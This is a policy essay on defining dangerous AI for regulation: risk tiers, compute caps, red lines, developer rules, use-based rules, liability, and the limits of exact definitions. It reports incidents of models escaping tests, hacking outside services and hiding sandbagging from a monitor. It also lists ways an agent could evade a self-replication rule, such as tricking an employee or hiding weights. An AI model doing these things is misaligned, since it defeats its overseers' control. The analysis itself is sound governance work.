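Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it can carry out complex, many-step tasks in the real world without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. A strongly general system performs tasks its developers never trained it for and can learn new ones. A strongly intelligent system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, or across a broad range of tasks if it is also general.

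A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive, while some chatbots can discuss anything but leave any action to the user. A system that combined autonomy, generality and intelligence could do almost any mental work without a person's help, and Aguirre doubts that anyone could control it.

He assigns systems to tiers mainly by how many of the properties they have. The second tier and above rely on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

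| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and a shutdown switch nobody can remove |
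| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Banned | Banned |

Developers of systems strong in all three would also face strict liability, which means paying for any harm the system caused even if they had been careful. Everyone responsible for the system would share that liability, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could instead face ordinary liability, which depends on fault, by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Developers of systems in the three lowest tiers should therefore usually avoid strict liability. A developer could also avoid it by using at most a tenth of the compute allowed under the caps.

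The caps would ban any model that takes more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train or runs at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. When Aguirre wrote, no one had used that much training compute. He estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second to process text as fast as a person, so the second cap would allow roughly 10,000 to 100,000 copies of such a model to work together.

Aguirre's way of counting computation closes two gaps in ordinary compute limits. He includes the training of the larger model in a distilled model's total, so a company can't get under the cap by distilling. For inference, he counts only computation that could have affected a given answer. A homework helper's millions of conversations don't affect one another, so popularity alone wouldn't put it over the cap. But he also suggests using the speed of the whole computing cluster as an approximation, which would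 count all the users together.

He wants the definition of anything banned to be "as crisp as possible", so the ban on superintelligence rests on the caps. The three properties have grey areas, so he uses them for licensing and liability instead.

### Scoring five systems

The table applies Aguirre's definitions to five systems. The personal assistant is a hypothetical product that uses a small language model to book travel and answer email by itself.

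| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | No | Disputed | Yes | RT-1 or RT-2 |
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Disputed | RT-1 or RT-2 |
| GPT-4 as a chatbot | Disputed | Yes | No | RT-1 or RT-2 |
| Personal assistant | Yes | Yes | No | RT-2 |
| GPT-6 Astra with tools | Yes | Yes | Disputed | RT-2 or RT-3 |

People can disagree about how general or capable an AI system is. Aguirre classes AlphaFold as narrow, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose. A self-driving car may crash less often than an expert driver but get stuck at roadworks that the expert would handle easily. Astra's 29-hour browser attack clearly shows its autonomy, but whether it matches experts across a broad range of tasks depends on which tasks count. Legal definitions of superintelligence have the same problem. For Astra, the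 answer would determine whether a training run had to be registered or needed the government's permission.

Counting properties also produces some odd results. Aguirre lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board and video games, as both general and intelligent. That puts it in RT-2, with compulsory audits, although it only plays games. A narrow, passive model with expert knowledge of virology has only one strong property, so it would fall in RT-1. Aguirre says such a model should probably go in a higher tier, but that would require judging the danger of its subject separately.

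Requiring all three properties removes some of the vagueness. Suppose each property is clearly present in 45% of systems, clearly absent in 45% and disputed in 10%, independently of the others. A rule based on one property would leave 10% of systems in doubt. A rule based on all three leaves a system in doubt only if no property is clearly absent and at least one is disputed, which is true of 0.55³ − 0.45³, or about 7.5%, of systems. A self-driving car, for example, can be ruled out of RT-3 without settling how intelligent it is, because it clearly lacks another of the properties. The lower tiers are vaguer, because a dispute about any property puts the number of properties a system has in doubt, and 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of systems have at least one disputed property.

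However, Aguirre says that pushing one of these properties very hard tends to raise the others. The leading models are clearly general and increasingly expert, so the tier for many of them will depend on autonomy alone, which is also the property a customer can most easily change.

### Adding tools and memory

A short program can turn a chatbot into an agent. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, and prompts it to choose the next step. It carries out that step, adds the result to the conversation and prompts the model again. For memory, it saves the model's notes in a file and includes them in later prompts. The weights don't change and the training compute stays the same. AutoGPT, a free program released within weeks of GPT-4, turned GPT-4 into an agent this way.

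Aguirre lists GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, but he also writes that developers can turn language models into agents with "wrappers". These claims can both be true if GPT-4 was too unreliable to complete long tasks in a wrapper. He points out that a 20-step task needs about 97% reliability at each step to succeed half the time. At 90% per step, it would succeed about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and at 99%, about 82%. A more accurate model therefore becomes more autonomous in the same wrapper, even if nobody intended it to.

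If the law assessed a model's autonomy only as sold, companies could sell passive models and leave customers to add the software that makes them autonomous. Aguirre avoids this by counting what someone could easily make a system do, and by treating a system as passive only if it would remain passive after modest changes. Almost no capable general model would meet that test, so developers of the most useful chatbots could not avoid strict liability on the grounds that their systems are passive.

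A regulator could treat models that a company runs on its own computers differently from models whose weights people can download. A company running a model itself can look for signs of wrappers, limit how long a task continues and cut off customers who break the rules, so it has some basis for calling the service passive. It can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights. Aguirre says regulators should assume that people will remove any removable safeguard from a widely available model, and it makes sense to assume that they will also add tools.

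### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has proposed Scientist AI, a design that would be intelligent and general but not autonomous. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. He worries that training chatbots to imitate people and earn rewards can give them goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown.

Scientist AI would learn to explain data instead. One part would propose theories about how the world works, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug will shrink a tumour. If one theory has a 60% chance of being right and gives the drug a 90% chance of working, and a rival theory has a 40% chance of being right and gives it a 40% chance of working, the answer is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%. The system would take no action and would have no goal that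 depended on what the doctor did.

The obvious objection is that a good predictor is most of what an agent needs. An outer program can list some possible actions, ask the predictor how likely each is to achieve a goal, carry out the best one and repeat:

next action = the action *a* with the highest P(goal | *a*, events so far)

If the goal is to get into a bank's network, and the predictor gives three methods a 5%, 20% and 60% chance of success, the program tries the third, so the combined system has a goal even though the predictor has none.

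This objection is strong against the claim that Scientist AI would be safe in anyone's hands, but weaker against the claim that it would avoid Bengio's main concern, an AI that starts pursuing goals nobody gave it. Somebody has to write the outer program and connect it to the world, so the remaining danger is mostly misuse. The operator can guard against misuse by controlling who asks questions, though this would not stop a thief who had copied the weights.

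Bengio also wants to use the predictor as a guardrail on AI agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. That limit would have to be very low. Suppose an agent took 100 actions, each with an independent 0.9% chance of causing serious harm. Every action would pass a 1% limit, but the chance that at least one caused serious harm would be 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 60%.

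Aguirre accepts that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with a limited ability to plan, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Such oracles would be much less useful, since a doctor who asks which drug to prescribe is asking what to do. The doctor could also get around the restriction by asking for each drug's chance of success.

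### Lists of forbidden behaviour

Another approach is to forbid particular acts, whatever kind of system performs them. In March 2024, scientists including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met in Beijing for an International Dialogue on AI Safety, as *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came out of the meeting and contains five prohibitions:

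- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- acting to increase its power unduly
- substantially helping people design weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
- consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025 and urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. It doesn't endorse particular red lines, but the campaign's page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, gives examples. Some would ban certain uses of AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons, and others would ban certain kinds of system, such as AI that can replicate without authorisation.

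The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by Stuart Russell and others, argues that governments usually enforce limits on use by punishing people afterwards, whereas limits on a system's behaviour can also become design requirements that developers must meet before release. The article recommends red lines that are clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere. It concedes that a ban on advice about weapons of mass destruction isn't very clear, because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows and intends.

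The Call's version would prohibit deploying AI that "facilitates" the development of such weapons. Astra arguably complies if officials judge the product, but arguably not if they judge the model without its biology filters. Another example is a ban on developing AI that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of it. This would seem to cover every model with downloadable weights, since nobody can switch off all the copies.

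The Call describes red lines as prohibitions that hold under any circumstances, and says the companies' safety frameworks have started to put them into practice. But those frameworks usually let a company continue once it has added safeguards, as OpenAI did when it released Astra two days after classing it as Critical. That may have been reasonable, but a red line in the Call's sense would have prohibited it.

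Governments have been slow to agree even on older proposals. The Call's examples include a ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control. In November 2026, countries agreed to continue talks on such weapons until 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Three days later, with five weeks left before the Call's deadline, the UN Secretary-General asked countries to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

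*AI Red Lines*, a research agenda on the Alignment Forum, argues for drawing the lines early because there may be no sudden change between today's models and superintelligence, so people could pass the point of no return without noticing.

### A testable rule against self-replication

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, suggests that experts make a red line precise by describing some behaviour that is definitely acceptable and some that definitely isn't, then using examples to narrow the grey area between them. According to the essay, self-replication is easier to define than seeking power, because copying involves identifiable actions.

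A rule against self-replication should allow an engineer to back up a model but forbid an agent from renting a server with stolen money and starting a copy of itself there. A testable version might read: "An AI system must not cause a copy of its own weights to run on any computer unless a named person has approved that copy in advance." Testers could put a system on a sealed network with its own weights and some spare computers, tell it that its operator is about to shut it down, and count how often it starts an unapproved copy.

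The rule leaves out several things that people who fear self-replication would want to cover:

- An agent trains a new model that is just as capable but has different weights.
- An agent copies its instructions and notes to another computer and connects them to the same online model, so no weights move.
- An agent tricks an employee into approving the copy.
- An agent hides a copy of its weights on an outside server but doesn't run it.

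Lawmakers can close each gap by making the rule broader. The Beijing statement covers the first case by including new systems "of similar or greater abilities". But that wording could also prohibit a coding agent from helping to build its company's next model, unless people approve and assist with the work. A ban on unapproved copies of instructions could apply to ordinary software that starts extra agents when a service is busy. Banning any stored copy would make an automatic backup illegal if the agent ran the backup program.

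None of these wordings would stop people from approving every step of a dangerous process. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which the Call's organisers helped write, urges limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. A company's managers could authorise all that work, so a rule that forbids only unauthorised improvement wouldn't limit it.

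People also disagree about whether AI has crossed this line. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) claimed in its title that it had. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the Call's lead organisers, wrote that replication was possible in principle but current systems couldn't yet do it at full scale on the internet. Both claims can be true, because making one working copy in an experiment is much easier than spreading across the internet while people try to stop it.

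### Ability, attempt and outcome

A rule against self-replication could forbid a system from being able to copy itself, from trying to, or from succeeding. The Beijing statement mixes these kinds of limits. Its rule that no system should "be able to" copy itself limits ability, but its rule on power forbids only actions. Its rule on cyberattacks forbids the ability to cause a particular outcome, serious financial loss.

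Four events from 2026 show how much the choice matters.

| Event | Did the system have the ability? | Did it make a forbidden attempt? | What was the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra attacked a browser in OpenAI's laboratory | Yes | No, its testers asked for the attack | No harm outside the laboratory |
| Astra hid deliberate underperformance from a monitor | Yes, in most cases | No, its testers told it to | No known effect on its safety rating |
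| An OpenAI research model got past its internet restrictions in September | Yes | Yes | Limited internet access |
| OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face in July | Yes | Yes | Break-ins at Hugging Face and four other services |

A ban on the ability would cover all four. It is the only one of these rules that can apply before a system has misbehaved, but it would also prohibit a model that security teams use to find flaws in their own software.

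A ban on outcomes has the opposite problem. Officials can usually establish that a break-in happened, but only after someone has suffered it. If the rule applied only to serious financial loss, as the Beijing wording does, it might not cover even the July attack, and it almost certainly wouldn't cover the September escape.

A rule against attempts would cover the July and September events but not the two exercises that testers requested. Deciding what counts as an attempt is difficult, because in human law that usually depends on what a person intended. Meta's model gained internet access by mistake and hacked a company. If testers had told a model in the same position that every computer it could reach was part of the exercise, it would have attacked a real company while following its instructions.

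A rule can avoid the question of intention by listing the computers a system may attack. Any attack on a computer outside the list would be a violation, whatever the model had been told and whether or not the attack worked. Investigators could check this from network records. The company would be responsible for a violation caused by its own configuration error, which seems right, since the victim's position is the same whether or not the attack was intended.

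It is much harder to show in advance that a system will never make such an attempt. If a model makes one in every 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs will find nothing about 90% of the time, while a million uses a day would produce about 100 attempts. Deliberate misuse is even harder to rule out, because attackers search for the rare prompts that work. The essay on the OECD's website says developers of current language models "probably" cannot prove that their systems will stay within a red line. It argues that they should then redesign the systems, as the builder of a nuclear plant would have to. This requirement, applied strictly, would keep most of today's general-purpose models off the market.

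A milder version would require a company to stop and investigate after each attempt, as OpenAI did in September. The penalties would need some care, because a large fine whenever a model tried to escape from a sealed test would give a company a good reason to run fewer tests. The first attempt anyone noticed might then be on the open internet.

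## Rules for developers, uses and harms

The limits described so far all require someone to decide which AI systems are dangerous. A government can avoid that decision by putting duties on the companies that build the most advanced AI, regulating particular uses such as hiring, or making developers pay for the harm their systems cause.

### Duties for the largest developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, the critic of compute limits, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that only five to ten American firms build frontier AI.

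Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug company. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug company can do very little to make a pill more dangerous after shipping it. They supervise the whole bank because a failure inside it can make a safe product risky overnight. Similarly, a widely used AI model needs constant protection against new attacks, and a fault in one system can spread to others, for example if a company uses a misaligned model to train the next one.

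Rules for a whole company can cover dangers that don't come from any one model. A spy might steal a valuable training method instead of a model's weights, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. A regulator who tested each model separately might pass both.

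Entity-based rules also make it less important to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and add software, so if a duty applies to each new model, someone has to decide which changes are large enough to count. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in its systems. It would also have less reason to avoid testing for them, because the law would apply to it whatever the tests found.

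### Revenue tests in California and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses part of this idea. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the law's compute limit and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a test based only on the company but think a mixture like this could be a sensible intermediate step.

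Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how they protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of using their own models internally. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of those internal risks, normally every three months. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would miss accidents during testing, such as the July attack on Hugging Face.

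Under SB 53, each company defines in its own framework the capability thresholds at which it has to act, and it can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies therefore decide what phrases such as "significantly help" mean. They must report "critical safety incidents", but the theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. This is a gap, because the best time to warn the authorities is before anyone gets hurt.

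Illinois adopted the same compute and revenue tests in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as the first state law to require independent audits. According to a California State Assembly analysis, California's legislators had dropped a proposed audit requirement to address opposition and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

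The Illinois audits start in 2028. Auditors will check whether a company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, but they won't decide whether its models are safe. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

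The table applies Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test and California's test to five imagined companies.

| Company | AI research spending | Revenue | Largest training run (FLOP) | Over $1 billion in spending? | Large developer in California? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | $8 billion | $20 billion | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| New laboratory with no products | $1.5 billion | None | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No |
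| Company that relies on smaller models and heavy inference | $2 billion | $3 billion | 6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Supermarket chain that forecasts demand | $50 million | $60 billion | 10²¹ | No | No |
| Biology start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model | $20 million | $5 million | 10²³ | No | No |

Revenue is a better measure of whether a company can afford to comply than of how dangerous its work is. In California, the new laboratory would have to publish basic facts about its model on release and report critical incidents, but it wouldn't need a framework or have to assess its internal use of the model. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose revenue rose from $200 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 wouldn't count as large until January 2028.

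Neither test covers the biology start-up, although its model could be the most dangerous in the table. SB 53 counts a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the limit, so slightly fine-tuning someone else's model doesn't qualify. The original developer may have followed every rule, but it can't control the copies of its model.

California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that entity-based rules won't be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, though they say the most advanced systems will still have dangers of their own that need watching. They suggest investing heavily in protecting infrastructure and, if only a manageable number of smaller firms build the risky systems, creating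 a separate set of rules for those firms. They worry that strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty, and they admit they have no very good answer.

The level of ability that a spending threshold corresponds to changes over time, much as it does for a compute limit. If costs fall threefold each year, research that costs $1 billion today will cost about $37 million in three years. Ball and Ramakrishnan can reply that their threshold is meant to follow the leading companies, not a fixed level of ability. They expect those companies and their budgets to change much more slowly than the models do, and to be easier for legislators to track.

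### What counts as one company

A developer that spends $1.8 billion a year could try to avoid a $1 billion threshold by splitting into two companies that each spend $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one. They expect such tricks to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. California counts companies under common control together, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a "person" to include a group of people acting in concert.

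These provisions work well when a company splits only on paper, but less well when the companies really are separate. Suppose a technology company with $100 billion in revenue owns 30% of a laboratory with $300 million in revenue and supplies all its chips. If the technology company controls the laboratory, their revenues are counted together and far exceed the limit. If it is only an influential investor, the laboratory's revenue is counted alone and is below the limit. California defines an affiliate by control but sets no percentage of ownership at which control begins.

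Someone also has to decide which spending counts. Suppose a company spends $700 million on training general-purpose models, $400 million on chips used for both research and customer service, and $300 million on self-driving software. Its spending is $900 million if half the cost of the chips counts and $1.1 billion if all of it does. Including the driving software would raise the total to $1.4 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers research aimed at performing "a wide range of intellectual tasks", so the definition of generality matters here too. Accountants can agree on how to divide the cost of the chips, but that won't settle whether a driving system built on a general model is general-purpose research.

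### The same model in hiring and in letters

The EU AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. It is also high-risk if its use is on a list that includes hiring and influencing elections.

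These rules don't apply yet. The rules for listed uses were due in August 2026 and those for products in August 2027, but the July 2026 amendments postponed them. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

Suppose an employer uses one language model for two hiring tasks. The model scores the applications and picks a shortlist before the manager sees them. After the manager has chosen someone, it drafts a letter to each applicant. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026) reports that scoring and shortlisting are high-risk under the draft guidelines even if a person makes the final decision. Drafting the letters probably isn't high-risk, because the Commission exempts a similar tool that tidies up promotion reports after managers have made their decisions.

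The two tasks use the same weights, so any limit on compute or tested ability would apply equally to both. It makes sense to treat them differently, because a bad score can lose someone a job without anyone noticing, while the manager can easily correct a clumsy letter.

The harder cases fall between these two. Suppose the model also writes a three-sentence summary of each application before the manager reads it. The Commission's draft exempts software that only organises CVs for later search, but not software that meaningfully shapes who gets a job. A summary that leaves out an applicant's most relevant experience could hurt their chances as much as a low score. The exemption also excludes software that evaluates applicants' personal characteristics, such as reliability, so the employer has to decide whether the summaries only organise information or also evaluate the applicant.

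Providers of general-purpose systems face a similar problem, because a system's classification depends on what its provider intends it to do. Under the draft, a chatbot advertised for almost any task counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly and consistently excludes the high-risk uses. DLA Piper (2026) warns that this requirement may be hard to meet, since excluding recruitment in the terms of service may not be enough if the advertising suggests using the product for it. An employer that gives a system a new high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties.

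Ball and Ramakrishnan object that rules for uses can burden far more people than rules for developers do. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs and services. They argue that it might have applied to an employer who posted a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the post. The Commission's draft gives their reading some support, since it also treats software that targets job adverts as high-risk.

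Supporters of use-based rules can answer that such cases call for better exemptions, like those in the Commission's draft for scheduling interviews and checking job adverts for discriminatory words. The Commission can also add uses to the list as new problems appear. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that regulating applications within a country is broadly feasible and already happening, but that regulating frontier AI development is much harder because compliance is difficult to verify.

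### Harm outside any intended use

A rule for uses can apply only once somebody plans to use a system for something. Before then, accidents can happen in testing, and a thief could steal the model's weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a model learns to deceive people during training, its later users can do little to detect or correct this, and may even be deceived themselves.

Providers are also unlikely to list the most serious misuses, such as using a chatbot to help make biological weapons, among a system's intended purposes. The Commission's draft defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" separately, as use outside the intended purpose. The EU covers some of these dangers through its separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, but those rules rely largely on a compute limit.

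A general agent causes a different problem because it can choose its own steps. Suppose the owner of a small firm tells an agent to "run the office" for a week. It might book a flight, answer customers, rank job applicants and rewrite the company's website. The owner never asked it to rank anyone, and its provider could not have listed everything it might do. If the provider has to treat the whole agent as high-risk, the hiring rules also apply when it books flights, but if excluding hiring in the instructions is enough to avoid those rules, the agent may still rank applicants.

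Dividing the work among several agents doesn't avoid this. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) notes that if several agents supply information for a decision, the Commission's draft treats them as one system. Someone then has to decide which agents contributed to the decision. It might be more practical for the agent's software to block hiring tasks or hand them to a person, though this works only as well as the software recognises those tasks.

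### Paying for harm

Strict liability, which Aguirre proposes for the most dangerous systems, makes a developer pay for harm its system causes, even if the developer was careful. The victim has to prove the harm and its cause, but not carelessness. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. A court decides what reasonable care required after the harm has happened.

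Neither approach needs a list of dangerous models. Suppose a developer believes its new model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, an expected loss of $10 million. A $2 million safeguard that halves this chance would reduce the expected loss by $5 million. If the developer would have to pay for all the damage, it has good reason to buy the safeguard, even if no regulator knows about the model.

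Some liability already exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that American common law includes a general duty of reasonable care, which California's vetoed SB 1047 would have spelled out for developers of the largest models. Aguirre's proposal would go further, but a court would first have to decide whether a system was autonomous, general and intelligent enough to be covered.

Liability works much less well when the damage would be more than the developer could pay. Let p be the chance of an accident, L the loss it would cause and A everything the company owns. The accident costs society p × L on average, but it costs the company only

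p × (the smaller of L and A)

A company worth $5 billion with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage imposes an expected loss of $1 billion on society. The company expects to pay only $5 million in damages, because it can't lose more than it has. It would therefore have no financial reason to buy a $50 million safeguard that removed the danger. An accident that killed everyone would leave nobody to sue, so the company would pay no damages at all.

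Compulsory insurance can help. If the company needed $50 billion of cover and the insurer judged the risk correctly, the premium would be about $50 million. Together with the $5 million of its own money at risk, that would be just enough to justify the safeguard. But an insurer would have to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened, and would probably want to inspect the model before selling a policy. An insurer, instead of a regulator, would then still be judging the model's danger in advance.

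Courts could also make companies pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been disasters. The company in the example would never pay for roughly $1 billion of the damage it is expected to cause. If a smaller accident had a 40% chance of happening before a disaster, the extra damages would have to be about $2.5 billion to make up for that. If the chance were 5%, they would have to be about $20 billion, four times what the company is worth. Extra damages therefore work best when smaller accidents are likely to happen first.

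### What counts as a cause

Liability also requires a court to decide who caused the harm. Suppose a small company downloads a model and removes its safeguards, a second company adds software that turns it into an agent, and a customer uses the agent to attack a hospital. The original developer made the attack possible, but three other parties made choices that led to it.

Courts already handle accidents with several causes and can divide the cost among the people responsible. Good records make this easier. A company that runs a model on its own computers can often reconstruct what the customer asked and how the model answered, but there may be no such record for a downloaded copy.

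Weapons advice is harder because much of the information is public. SB 53 isn't a general liability law, but its definition of catastrophic risk includes such a test. It excludes risk from information that is publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a similar AI model. Suppose a model turns facts from 40 published papers into a step-by-step plan that a beginner can follow, and no such plan was already public. A court would have to decide whether the plan was substantially similar to the papers, which could depend on how much the model helped that particular beginner.

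Ball has proposed limiting lawsuits against developers over customers' misuse of their models. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes a system in which private organisations licensed by the government would set safety standards, and developers that chose to meet them would be protected from such claims. This would make developers' costs more predictable, and Ball sees it as a temporary arrangement until people know more about the risks. But courts would still have to distinguish a customer's misuse from a fault in the model. If a customer asks an agent to test the security of one website and it breaks into another, both the request and the model may be to blame.

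## Whether an exact line could exist

Every limit discussed so far restricts some harmless systems and misses some dangerous ones. Better measurements might fix this, unless no exact line exists. People who doubt that one exists may mean that safety shades gradually into danger, that no procedure could sort every program correctly, or that a model is safe or dangerous only in a particular setting. These claims have very different consequences for a law.

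### A model that improves in tiny steps

The sorites puzzle about heaps of sand is the standard argument against sharp boundaries. *Vagueness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives its three premises: ten thousand grains make a heap, adding or removing one grain never changes whether something is a heap, and one grain is not a heap. Each sounds true, but they can't all be true, because removing one grain at a time eventually reduces ten thousand grains to one.

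AI training produces the same puzzle. Suppose a developer makes a million small adjustments to a model's weights and saves a copy after each one. The first copy writes gibberish, and the last can break into hospital networks without human help.

1. The first copy is safe.
2. If a copy is safe, the next one is too, since it differs by only one tiny adjustment.
3. Therefore, the last copy is safe.

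The conclusion is false, so something must be wrong with the second premise, although nobody can identify the copy where it fails. If a million adjustments make a model dangerous by raising its chance of breaking into a given network evenly from 0% to 50%, each one adds 0.00005 percentage points. No test could detect so small a change.

*Vagueness* (Mahtani 2018) names three popular theories of how to solve the puzzle. On the epistemic theory, one copy is the last safe one, but we can't know which. On the degree theory, the statement "this copy is safe" gradually becomes less true along the series. Supervaluationists think there are many acceptable places to draw the line, and that a copy is definitely safe only if it is safe on all of them. On all three theories, the first copy is safe and the last one isn't, so lawmakers don't have to choose a theory.

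Suppose everyone agrees that the copies up to number 300,000 are safe and those from 700,000 on are dangerous. A legal limit anywhere in between sorts all the clear cases correctly. The choice between 500,000 and 500,001 is arbitrary, but a limit at 10 or 999,990 would misclassify many clear cases. Lawmakers choose a driving age in the same way.

Endicott's *Vagueness in Law* (2000) argues that vagueness is a feature of law itself, so judges can't always decide a case just by applying the law, though in many cases they can. Endicott's *Law and Language*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses *Garner v Burr* (1951), a British case about a chicken coop on wheels. The law required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres. The magistrates thought the coop wasn't a vehicle, but the appeal court held that it was. Nobody would have doubted that a lorry was a vehicle. Endicott adds that the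 answer might have been different if the law had taxed vehicles, because a rule's purpose affects how its words should be read. Legal systems have courts partly to settle such disputes, and an AI law would need someone with the authority to do the same.

Much of the doubt about real models, though, comes from limited testing rather than vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness explains that the doubt in a borderline case comes from the concept, not from a lack of tests. The word "many" in OpenAI's definition of Critical is vague, but in August 2026 the company's main problem was that it had only a few days of test results for Astra.

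A developer could make the mistake in this puzzle by comparing each model only with the one before and finding every step acceptable. If each release is 10% more dangerous than the last, 20 releases later the model is about 6.7 times as dangerous (1.1²⁰). Comparing each model with a fixed baseline avoids this mistake. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's risk reports are meant to describe a model's absolute risk even when it adds little to the risk from other models.

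### What no program can decide

Even if everyone agreed on an exact definition of harm, no procedure could apply it correctly to every possible program. The proof starts from the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will eventually finish or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can solve this problem correctly for every program and input.

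Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker predicts that it will finish, and finishes if the checker predicts that it will loop forever. The checker would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies this result to dangerous AI. It describes a program called HaltHarm, which runs another program, T, in isolation and then harms people if T finishes. A checker that could always predict harm could therefore also determine whether T finishes, whatever program T is. Turing proved that no program can do this for every T, so there can't be a perfect harm checker.

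Rice's theorem, from 1953, is more general. It covers any property of a program's input-output behavior that some programs have and others lack, such as accepting exactly one password. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that property. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived.

They state Rice's theorem too broadly, as if it covered every property that some programs have and others lack. It doesn't cover facts about the program itself, such as the length of its code. It also doesn't cover a model's number of parameters or its training compute. Inspectors can check whether a model exceeds a compute limit, but the theorem is one reason they can't always work out from its code how it will behave.

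### What the impossibility leaves open

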